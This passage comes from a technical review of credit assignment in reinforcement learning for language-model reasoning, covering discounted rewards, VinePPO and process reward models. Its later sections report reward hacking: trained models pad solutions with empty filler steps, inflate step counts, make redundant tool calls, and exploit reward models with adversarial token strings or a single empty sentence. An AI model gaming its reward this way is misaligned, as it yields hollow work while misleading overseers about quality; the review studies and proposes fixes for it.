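The length bias could also explain why solutions got shorter, and the experiments don't rule this out. A trace favors stopping when a solution does worse than the group average. Long solutions probably fail more often, since one that hits the 2,048-token limit may have no answer to check. The weights would then push the model to stop sooner, whether or not stopping helped. At $\lambda = 0.9$, this only affects choices that could end the text within about 40 tokens. One could test this explanation by using weights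 of the same average size that don't depend on the remaining length. If solutions still got shorter, the credit for uncertain tokens would be the more likely cause.

S-trace's answers were shorter, but its higher pass@16 shows that it didn't solve fewer problems within 16 attempts. Pass@16 counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 attempts succeeds, so it is a weaker measure of how reliable a single answer is.

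### Discounting the reward

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) builds a preference for shorter answers into the reward. It multiplies the score for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length. GRPO then spreads the discounted score equally over the tokens as usual. Here $\gamma$ changes the score of the whole solution and therefore the objective, so it is not interchangeable with $\lambda$, even though the two appear only as a product in the trace formulas.

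The preference for brevity can reduce accuracy. For the hasty approach described earlier (100 tokens, 60% success) and the careful one (1,000 tokens, 90%), the expected rewards are $0.6\,\gamma^{100}$ and $0.9\,\gamma^{1000}$, which are equal at $\gamma \approx 0.99955$. The careful approach has the higher expected reward when $\gamma$ is above this value, as at 0.9999, and the hasty one does when $\gamma$ is below it, as at 0.999.

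Ayoub and colleagues prove that a $\gamma$ close enough to 1 avoids this. Let $p$ be a policy's success rate, $L$ the average number of tokens in its successful solutions, and $\varepsilon = 1 - \gamma$. The expected discounted reward is then

$$p\,\big(1 - \varepsilon\,(L-1)\big) + \text{terms of order } \varepsilon^2.$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, any difference in $p$ outweighs a difference in $L$. For any finite set of policies, there is some $\gamma$ below 1 above which the best policy has the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful solutions. Discounting then changes the objective only by breaking ties. How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the model and the problems. In practice, the search was for the strongest discount that didn't lower training accuracy.

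The proof shows that a mild discount acts only as a tie-breaker in determining which policy is best, but GRPO's way of computing credit can give the discount a larger effect during training. Suppose all eight solutions to a problem are correct. Without a discount, their credits are all zero. With a discount, their scores differ very slightly by length, and dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to ordinary size. On problems the model has already mastered, standard GRPO would therefore favor shorter solutions about as strongly at $\gamma = 0.9999$ as at 0.999. Removing that division would bring training closer to the theory.

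Their experiments mostly bear out the prediction. For two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with three training seeds each:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
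| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

Microsoft's Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on harder problems, also wrote shorter solutions on all four of their benchmarks. On the AMC, a school mathematics competition, Phi-4's solutions shrank by 37% while its accuracy rose from 51% to 61%, but its accuracy on olympiad problems fell by about a percentage point. The comparison isn't at equal numbers of solutions, because Ayoub and colleagues evened out the amount of training text where shorter solutions would have left the discounted model with less, for instance by having it write more solutions.

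In a sweep over $\gamma$ on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lower values reliably shortened the answers but sometimes made them less accurate. Ayoub and colleagues also found that accuracy on GSM8K dropped by half a point to a point when the discount covered the whole response instead of just the reasoning. This happened because the model occasionally left out tags that the checking program needed, or zeros from the end of long numbers.

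## Scoring steps by sampling continuations

One can estimate the value of a partial solution by having the model complete it several times and counting how often it gets the right answer. This *Monte Carlo* estimate, an average over random samples, doesn't need a critic (a second model that predicts the value), but it requires generating a lot of text.

### Measuring a step's value

Let $h_t$ be the text before step $t$. The model writes $k$ separate continuations from $h_t$, which score $R_1, \dots, R_k$. The estimated value and the step's credit are

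$$\hat V(h_t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i, \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t).$$

For the last step, the solution's own score $R$ replaces $\hat V(h_{t+1})$. This is GAE's credit at $\lambda = 0$, with measured values instead of a critic's predictions.

Each continuation succeeds with probability $V$, so the variance of the estimate is $V(1-V)/k$. With $V = 0.5$ and nine continuations, the variance is 0.028 and the standard deviation is 0.17. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard deviation is about 0.24. A step that truly raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 would get negative credit about a quarter of the time. The noise is much smaller where the model is almost sure to succeed or fail. At $V = 0.98$, the standard deviation of the estimate is below 0.05.

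The policy gradient is unbiased for any $k$, even 1, if the continuations come from the current model, use the same sampling settings and length limit as the real solutions, and are checked by the same program. They must also be separate from the solution that receives the credit. Otherwise the estimate at $h_t$ would depend on the step that follows it and would not be a valid baseline.

Finally, the restart has to recreate the original situation. This is nearly automatic for pure text, although Zhang warns that feeding text back into a model doesn't restore the generating software's exact state, which can add some noise. If an agent edits files or browses the web, its surroundings also have to be restored. Zhang shows that if the recorded text omits something that affects the outcome, it may be impossible to determine even the sign of a step's credit from the record.

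### VinePPO

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) replaced PPO's critic with these estimates in *VinePPO*. They split each solution into steps at line breaks and punctuation, sampled nine continuations per step, and gave all the tokens in a step the same credit. They used the continuations only to estimate values and didn't train on them.

In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the model has to find the vertex of a parabola. The two steps that complete the square get +0.2 and +0.5, and the routine algebra around them gets 0. In another, the model substitutes into the wrong function, and that step gets −0.6. A third example, in which the model adds two fractions, is less convincing. One harmless step gets −0.3 and another gets +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues accept that neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful, but they treat the changes in the chance of success as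 real. A single estimate that came out too low between the two steps would produce the same pattern, because the same estimate is used for the end of one step and the start of the next.

VinePPO was tested on models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, using grade-school and competition problems. It had the highest test accuracy in all four combinations, ahead of PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods, and its lead was larger on the competition problems. It also had higher test accuracy at any given training accuracy.

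Each training step took longer with VinePPO than with PPO, 380 seconds instead of 80 for the smaller model and 583 instead of 312 for the larger. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer steps and about 3 times less time for the smaller model, and in 2.8 times fewer steps and about 1.5 times less time for the larger. (Based on the average step times, the saving for the smaller model would be closer to 1.9 times.) These timings don't include GRPO, which was compared with VinePPO using the same number of training solutions, without counting the continuations. For a ten-step solution, nine continuations from the start of each step contain about 50 times as much text as the solution itself.

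### How badly the critic ranked steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested PPO's critic against values measured with 256 continuations. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance.

Yet the same critic had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which normally indicates good training. A critic can score that high by identifying which problems are easy and which solutions have already gone wrong. But policy gradients depend on how well the critic distinguishes between possible next steps from the same position, and the differences in value between those steps account for little of the total variance.

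The critic's predictions fell within 0.05 of the measured value up to 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the sampled estimates. Nine continuations can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of 0.5, since the nearest fractions are 4/9 and 5/9. So most of the accurate sampled estimates must have been at positions where success or failure was nearly certain. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success, which suggests that such positions are common.

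The gain from VinePPO probably came from less noise rather than from removing a bias, so the critic's ranking failure explains VinePPO's lead less directly than it seems to. The VinePPO paper found that PPO worked best at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline, so PPO never used it to compare next steps. VinePPO replaced $R$ with an average over nine outcomes and also replaced the baseline.

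### The price of less noise

Suppose the only step that matters in the earlier 100-step solution is in the middle. Under equal credit, an irrelevant step's credit has a variance of 0.25. With nine continuations per step, the variance is $2 \times 0.25/9 \approx 0.056$ for steps before the decisive one. After it, the chance of success is 0.9 or 0.1, so the variance is $2 \times 0.09/9 = 0.02$. The average is 0.038, so sampling continuations needs about 6.6 times fewer solutions than equal credit to reach the same level of noise.

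But the continuations contain about 450 times as much text as the solution they score, and equal credit is nearly 70 times as efficient per generated token. Changing $k$ hardly helps, because doubling it halves the noise but nearly doubles the text. A complete new solution gives information about all 100 steps, while a continuation gives information only about the two steps next to its starting point.

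The difference is smaller for solutions with few steps and for problems where most positions almost guarantee success or failure. It also depends on the hardware, since generating a token can take much less compute time than training on it.

### Matching the budgets

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They did 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested sampled step values on the four Qwen models. They gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, including continuations, and also compared methods at equal GPU time. They fixed their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study, but recorded them in their own project files instead of a public registry.

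They cut each solution at five evenly spaced positions and sampled four continuations from each. The change in success rate across each of the six segments was then added to GRPO's usual credit. If solutions run to the length limit, the continuations contain

$$4 \times \Big(\tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{4}{6} + \tfrac{3}{6} + \tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}\Big) = 10$$

times as much text as the solution, which is 10/11 or 91% of the total. Singh and colleagues measured 91% too. On a budget of 12.25 million tokens, the method made 50 updates while plain GRPO made 584.

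For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, step values led GRPO by 1.5 percentage points on competition problems after equal numbers of updates. At equal tokens they trailed by 14.3 points, and at equal training time by 7.8. Singh and colleagues then repeated the comparison on twelve new random seeds, with fewer continuations as well:

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Lead at equal updates | Lead at equal tokens | Lead at equal training time |
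|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The gap is smaller when measured by training time because the software generates continuations in large batches and the model doesn't train on them. With the same number of tokens, a run took 0.14 hours with four continuations per cut and 0.43 hours with plain GRPO. The other three Qwen models trailed by 8 to 10 points at equal tokens, with three seeds each.

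Part of the 14-point gap comes from the 380-token limit on answers. At the start of training, the limit cut off 73% of the model's answers, so under every method the model first had to learn to finish within it, which it learned better with 584 updates than with 50. When Singh and colleagues raised the limit to 768 tokens, which cut off only 20% of answers, the gap at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points.

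Both methods also used the same learning rate. Less noisy updates can usually support a higher learning rate, so using the same rate favors the method that makes more updates. In a pilot with three seeds, taking four optimizer steps on each batch instead of one raised the step-value method's accuracy by 7.7 points and lowered GRPO's by 5.9 points. The step-value method was still about 7 points behind ordinary GRPO at the same number of tokens.

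Another objection to adding step values to GRPO's credit is that GRPO's noise remains. Singh and colleagues found that the randomness of four continuations accounted for only 4% of the update's mean squared size. That may be why extra continuations hardly improved their updates, whereas VinePPO, which drops the outcome credit, improved steadily as $k$ rose from 1 to 9. But dropping GRPO's credit didn't help in another pilot. At equal tokens, value differences alone scored 25.8%, the sum scored 26.0% and GRPO scored 40.8%.

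### Testing the gradient

Training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes test a proposed form of credit on a fixed batch first. They compute the update it would produce and check whether that update points in a direction that should raise accuracy. Singh and colleagues ran two such tests.

The first compares the direction of the step-based update with that of a reference gradient, which Singh and colleagues estimated with separate continuations. GRPO's update is a weighted sum of one vector per solution, so they removed everything such a sum could produce from both, leaving the part that only step-level credit can add. On four batches, the average cosine between the two remainders was 0.84. Randomly shuffling the step credits within each solution gave −0.01, as did an implicit reward used as another control.

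The second test also accounts for noise. For an update $u$ and a reference gradient $\hat g$, it computes the *efficiency*

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\langle u, \hat g\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2},$$

which is proportional to the best improvement one can expect from a single step of plain gradient descent. With four continuations per cut, the update was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO's, but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token.

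Per token, this test ranked one, two and four continuations in the same order as training did, but it was less reliable about the size of the effects. Singh and colleagues predicted final accuracy by assuming that a method with a tenth of GRPO's efficiency learns as much from ten tokens as GRPO learns from one. They predicted 35.9%, 31.9% and 27.5% for one, two and four continuations, and the models reached 34.3%, 29.9% and 26.3%. An error of one or two points doesn't matter when a method is 7 to 15 points behind, but it is as large as the gains reported for many new methods.

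### Well-aimed credit that did harm

The direction test failed more seriously in a separate experiment with 32 updates and ten times the learning rate. Here Singh and colleagues subtracted each solution's average step credit, rescaled the result and added it to GRPO's credit with an adjustable weight. At weights from 0.25 to 1, accuracy stayed within 3 points of GRPO's over 14 seeds, but at a weight of 5 it ended 12.4 points lower.

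They followed the direction of the update during two of the high-weight runs. Its cosine with the reference never fell below 0.969, yet in one of the runs accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The model's answers stayed about the same length, but its choice of words became more random. Entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, while it stayed near 0.2 at a low weight. The model also moved about 30 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence.

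Singh and colleagues suggest that the training updates based on step credit went too far. A gradient only describes the effect of a very small change, so 32 large updates can still produce a bad result even if the direction is correct. In longer runs, the same learning rate made every method worse, including plain GRPO, which supports this explanation.

The reference gradient may also be wrong in the same way as the credit. Both came from continuations of at most 200 tokens, though solutions could run to 380. A sound opening that needs 250 more tokens would usually count as a failure. Two sets of continuations with the same cutoff would share this error, so a high cosine shows that the credit is reproducible but not that it is right. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reference depends on how long the continuations are and where the cuts fall. They also measured accuracy with the model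 always choosing its most likely token, whereas the gradient is for randomly sampled answers.

At a weight of 4, where both versions used the same scaling, real step credit lowered accuracy by 5.2 points over training, while the shuffled control raised it by 2.2. So the size of the credit values alone didn't cause the drop. Random errors partly cancel over many updates, but credit with a consistent pattern keeps pushing the model in the same direction. The drop could therefore come from following a good direction too far or from a shared error that builds up. Repeating the experiment with full-length continuations and a lower learning rate would help to tell these explanations apart.

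Either way, the experiment is weak evidence against accurate credit itself. With full-length continuations, a lower rate and no centering, step values outperformed GRPO after the same number of updates.

### Training on the continuations

Some methods also train on the 91% of generated text that would otherwise be discarded. SPO-tree and TreeRL, both published in 2025, arrange the samples as a tree. The model writes several openings, continues each in several ways, and branches again. A position's value is the share of finished solutions branching from it that are correct, so the same solutions provide the values and train the model.

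According to Singh and colleagues' summary, SPO-tree branches six ways at each of three levels, producing 216 complete solutions. If the levels are equally long, the tree contains as much text as $(6 + 36 + 216)/3 = 86$ solutions, 40% of what 216 separate solutions would contain. A segment's credit is its value minus the average value of its siblings, and only tokens that the model chose with probability below 0.9 receive it. TreeRL branches where the model is least certain. Its credit for a segment is the gain in value over the original prompt plus the gain over the previous branch point, scaled down for segments that many solutions share.

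Singh and colleagues tested a simpler version with one level of branching and two continuations per cut. They also tested a variant modeled on VinePPO, which used value differences alone and four optimizer steps per batch. This time they allowed answers of up to 768 tokens and trained every method for at least as long as GRPO. The results for eight seeds, in points relative to GRPO, were:

| Method | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
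|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −6.6 | −3.3 |
| One continuation per cut | −4.2 | −1.1 |
| VinePPO-style, four optimizer steps | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| Two continuations per cut, also used for training | −4.6 | −5.2 |

Training on the continuations saved tokens but took far more time, with each round of updates lasting 45 seconds, compared with 6 for GRPO. The two methods that trailed GRPO by 1.1 points nearly tied with it. With one continuation per cut, the uncertainty ranges from 2.8 points behind GRPO to half a point ahead, and the method took 25% more training time on average to match GRPO's result.

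### Where sampling could still pay

None of these runs reproduces VinePPO, SPO-tree or TreeRL. VinePPO used nine continuations at natural step boundaries, models already fine-tuned on the task, and batches of 512 solutions, compared with 64 in these runs. Singh and colleagues note that a faithful version of any of these methods might trade compute against accuracy differently. Their models were also small and their answers short, and the largest version of the method made only about 50 updates.

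The case for sampled values is strongest when good problems, rather than computing power, are scarce. Once a model has learned to solve a problem, GRPO gets nothing more from it, so it may be worth using more tokens to credit the right steps before then. VinePPO's higher test accuracy at equal training accuracy supports this. Comparisons based on tokens or GPU-hours capture that benefit only through the final test score.

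Longer solutions don't clearly strengthen the case for sampling continuations. The noise from equal credit grows with the number of steps, but so does the compute needed to sample from each one. Sampling at only a few promising points would avoid that growth in compute, if those points could be found efficiently. Singh and colleagues spaced their cuts evenly and didn't try to find such points.

When compute is limited, changes that use less of it are hard to beat. Singh and colleagues also tried using a quick prediction from the prompt to choose problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time. At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, but gave no significant gain on the other four. Doubling plain GRPO's learning rate at the start of training came within half a point of those gains.

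In their pilots, Singh and colleagues also compared two ways of using scores from a ready-made process reward model. When they used the scores as rewards, the language model stopped putting its answers in the required box, and accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding the outcome reward didn't prevent the collapse. When they used the scores only as a baseline for the outcome reward, accuracy ended within 0.2 points of GRPO's.

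## Adding up step scores: how models learned to pad their reasoning

Scoring steps with a process reward model (PRM) takes much less compute than sampling continuations. The PRM processes a solution once and gives each step a score, usually between 0 and 1. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added these scores to the reward for a correct answer. The model trained on this reward learned to write long strings of empty steps, and its accuracy fell below its starting level.

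### What the score measures

A PRM is a language model that learns from labeled steps. Let $y_k$ be 1 if step $k$ has a good label and 0 if it has a bad one, and let $r_k$ be the PRM's score for that step. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_k \big[\,y_k \log r_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-r_k)\,\big],$$

which pushes each score toward the probability that the step has a good label. What the score means therefore depends on what the labels mean.

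The best-known labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), for which OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to problems from the competition mathematics dataset MATH. A step was "positive" if it was correct and made progress, "neutral" if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and "negative" otherwise. The main results count neutral steps as positive, so a step's score depends only on whether it is correct. This made little difference when the PRM was choosing the best of 1,860 finished solutions. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 77.4% when neutral steps counted as negative.

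Their labeling process had already shown signs of trouble. In an early phase, solutions continued from steps that labelers had approved, and they often got stuck in endless neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress.

Labels can also measure value instead of correctness. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds and notes that a correct step doesn't necessarily raise the chance of success. The labels used by Gao and colleagues behave more like correctness labels, though they look like value labels. Gao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write eight continuations for each step, and they labeled the step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. If each continuation succeeds with probability $V$, the step is labeled correct with probability $1-(1-V)^8$. A step that raises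 $V$ from 0.3 to 0.9 raises that probability only from 94% to almost 100%. The label mostly indicates whether the problem is still solvable, which it usually is after an empty step.

Whether extra steps can raise a solution's score also depends on how the step scores are combined. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them to rate a whole solution. Since no score exceeds 1, an extra step can never raise the product. If the scores are added instead, every extra step with a positive score raises the total.

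### Eight fillers for one right answer

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH. The total reward for a solution with $K$ steps was

$$c\,R + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are the weights of the outcome reward $R$ and the step scores. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Training on the outcome reward alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy was down to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, while the number of steps and the length of the solutions rose sharply.

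In one sample, the model was asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", which contained no mathematics but received PRM scores between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps included "Step ready", which scored 0.12, and "Step nothing", which scored 0.13. The total reward for the solution was 146.42. Since no step can score above 1, the solution must have had at least 142 steps, even if the total includes a reward for a correct answer. In other samples, the steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

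Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and step scores have full weight ($c = \alpha = 1$). Eight filler steps scoring 0.13 each add up to 1.04, more than the correct answer. Gao and colleagues set $c = 5$ in their training runs, so it took 39 such fillers to outweigh a correct answer, or only six steps like "Solve" at 0.93. With a larger $c$, it takes more steps, but the model can keep adding them until it reaches the limit on the solution's length.

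The objective itself has changed, so better estimates don't help. When a filler step doesn't change the chance of success, its true advantage under this reward is positive, because it adds 0.13 with no penalty. A more accurate PRM might not help either, since one that scored correctness perfectly would still give an empty but true statement a 1.

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model had a coefficient of 0.1, so a filler scoring 0.13 still increases the total reward as long as the trained model makes it less than $e^{1.3} \approx 3.7$ times as likely as the original model would. Language models readily continue a repetition, so after a few fillers the original model would probably also give another one a high probability, making the penalty for adding it almost zero.

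Gao and colleagues also tried standardizing the step scores, as DeepSeek had done in 2024, but this only delayed the collapse. Accuracy fell from 29.7% after the second pass to 12.4% after the fifth. A learned model that scored only the finished solution was harmless but didn't help, probably because a program was already checking the answers.

### Padding a correct solution on purpose

To test possible fixes without a full training run, Gao and colleagues took a correct solution to a problem about splitting 220 baseball cards among brothers and padded it by hand. They added nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the final sentence. They checked whether each reward scheme scored the padded version higher than the original.

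Summing the step scores strongly favored nonsense steps and repeated middle steps. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step did too, because any step that scores above the penalty still raises the total. Dividing the sum by the number of steps limits the total, but it favored the padded solution when the final sentence was repeated often enough, because an average rises whenever the added text scores better than the rest.

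Later training runs showed that averaging can fail in practice too. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using a PRM that judged solutions without access to the correct answers. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the PRM marked correct, and the rest was its verdict on the whole solution. The model responded with "step inflation", padding its solutions with trivial correct steps to raise that share. If one step in a four-step solution is wrong, adding 16 such steps raises the share from 75% to 95%.

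Another version caused the opposite problem, "step reduction". Each step in a solution of $K$ steps earned $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, and the algorithm subtracted the average over all steps of all solutions to the problem. If a group contains a one-step solution and a ten-step solution, both entirely correct, the single step earns 1, the other ten earn 0.1 each, and the average is 0.18. Before rescaling, the one-step solution gets a credit of +0.82, while the first step of the ten-step solution gets −0.82, even though that solution contains no mistake.

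Rahman and colleagues got their best result by basing the reward only on the PRM's evaluation of the whole solution. The model then averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when it trained on checked answers. The PRM still evaluated every step before the whole solution, but the language model no longer received a separate reward for each one.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs that keep the step rewards but limit what padding can earn. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from every score and replaces anything positive with zero:

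$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

Under Clip, good steps add nothing to the total reward and poor ones reduce it, so a model can't raise its reward by writing more steps. The logarithm of Lightman and colleagues' product has the same property, since it is a sum of terms that are never positive. However, if sound but difficult steps often score below $\eta$, Clip penalizes long solutions more than short ones.

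*Delta* subtracts the score of the next step. The last step gets no step reward, because the outcome reward already covers it:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1,\\ r_{K-1} & k = K-1,\\ 0 & k = K. \end{cases}$$

These add up to the first score, $r_1$, because all the others cancel. The step rewards can't total more than 1, however many steps the model writes.

This example compares the schemes on a made-up four-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, with and without ten extra steps inserted before the last one. It leaves out the outcome reward and sets $\eta$ to 0.7.

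| Scheme | Original | With ten fillers at 0.13 | With ten bland steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Sum minus 0.1 per step | 3.1 | 3.4 | 11.6 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Clip | 0 | −5.7 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Clip punishes the obvious nonsense but is indifferent to bland steps that score well. Delta is indifferent to both.

The total doesn't fully describe what Delta reinforces, though. PPO credits a step with the rewards from that step onward, and Gao and colleagues show that for every step but the last this comes to $\alpha r_k + cR$, which still includes the step's own score. A high score for step $k+1$ lowers the reward for step $k$, but the credit for step $k+1$ doesn't include that earlier reward. Training therefore still favors steps that score well, even if they contribute little. Delta removes the credit for the scores of all later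 steps, which had let long runs of filler earn so much. This limits the incentive to pad, but it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a penalty much like Clip for agents that work through software tools. A language model judges parts of the agent's workflow, and an agent could mislead it by running the same test command several times. Automatic checks therefore give −1 to steps that match known tricks, such as repeated commands or commands that do nothing, and 0 to all others. Because no step scores above 0, an agent can't build up reward from these checks by adding steps.

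### Small gains over the outcome reward

Both repairs stopped the collapse. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Clip alone reached 30.3%, Delta alone 30.7% and the combination 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the outcome reward by itself. Gao and colleagues then trained five more models with the combination. These are the MATH scores when each model always picks its likeliest token ("greedy") and when it samples:

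| Model | Outcome only, greedy | With Clip and Delta, greedy | Outcome only, sampled | With Clip and Delta, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.6% | 31.4% | 27.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.3% | 70.9% | 66.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.1% | 60.5% | 56.4% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.2% | 83.4% | 80.0% | 81.2% |

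The average gain is about 0.4 points for greedy answers and 1.2 for sampled ones. Gao and colleagues say that the step rewards helped on every measure except greedy accuracy for Qwen2-Math-7B, but their results also show a small drop for Qwen2-7B in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. They don't report repeating the runs with different seeds, and most of the greedy differences are small enough to be due to chance. The sampled scores are more convincing because all six improved.

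The gains may be small partly because each update used at least 8,192 solutions, which already averages out much of the noise.

Another approach is to use step scores only early in training. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers with software tools. A Gemini model scored every turn, and a different Gemini model helped judge the finished work. Each turn's credit was the usual GRPO credit plus half the turn's own score, standardized against scores for the same turn in other attempts. As with Delta, a turn got no credit for the scores of later turns.

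The agent padded its work anyway. At first it learned from the scores to use its tools better and to look at the footage. As training went on, it reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls, and its turn scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks. By the end, it did worse on three of the four kinds of task than an agent trained only on outcomes.

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the training but faded the weight of the turn scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. This kept the early benefit. The overall score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcomes alone and 0.284 before training. On the longest tasks (more than 60 turns), the agent scored 0.293 with the fading weight, 0.239 with the fixed weight and 0.201 with outcomes alone. Once the weight is zero, only the outcome is rewarded, so training no longer reinforces habits that only raised the turn scores.

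A model that writes critiques of other models' answers also learned to pad. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes rewarding such a model for matching critiques written by people. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, which raised the process reward while the outcome reward fell. The fix was to tell the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

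### High scores without a sum

Padding exploits the way a trainer combines the scores. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026) tested how easily the scores themselves could be exploited in three openly available PRMs, two from Skywork with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and one from Qwen with 7 billion.

They began by editing existing solutions. Some edits changed only the wording, while others broke the logic or the link to the question. The average changes in score for the two larger PRMs were:

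| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

A good scorer should ignore rephrasing, and both did. But an unfounded assumption barely changed Skywork's scores, and Qwen's scores were nearly the same when the question was removed. The results for unrelated questions are unclear, because the paper's text says that Skywork reliably detects the mismatch and Qwen mostly misses it, but Qwen's average score drops more.

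Next, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens, mostly connectives like "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the average score the small Skywork model gave from 0.24 to 0.95. On eight flawed solutions to other problems, the same string raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score changed by less than 0.1, and the attack failed on Qwen.

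Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on AIME problems, using only a PRM's score as the reward. They used the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest step score for Qwen, rather than adding up the step scores.

With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The model wrote elaborate but faulty mathematics. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so a scorer that checks for errors has nothing to penalize. Lightman and colleagues' labelers might have labeled it neutral.

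To see how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained model's solutions rephrased. The average score dropped from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained model had scored 0.25, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

They conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". The Skywork results fit that description fairly well, but the Qwen model's large drops for changed numbers and unfounded assumptions don't, and its failure in training had more to do with rewarding empty answers than fluent ones. The low accuracy is hard to interpret because AIME problems are very difficult for a model this small and no comparison run used an outcome reward, though the perfect score for an empty answer doesn't depend on that comparison.

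### Step rewards for deduction puzzles

Steps can also be rewarded without a learned scorer. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried many designs on two sets of synthetic puzzles and found none that worked. In one set, the model has to work out the price of a dish from a chain of equations between prices. In the other, it has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. Half of the puzzles lack the necessary information, and the model should say so.

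They split the reasoning into steps by sentence, by line or by explicit tags. In some versions, the outcome reward went only to the answer and the step rewards went to the reasoning. In others, the reasoning received a mixture of both. The step rewards came from a language model acting as judge, from rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, or from the model's uncertainty about its next token. None of these variants gave a useful learning signal on either set of puzzles for any of the three Qwen models, which had 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

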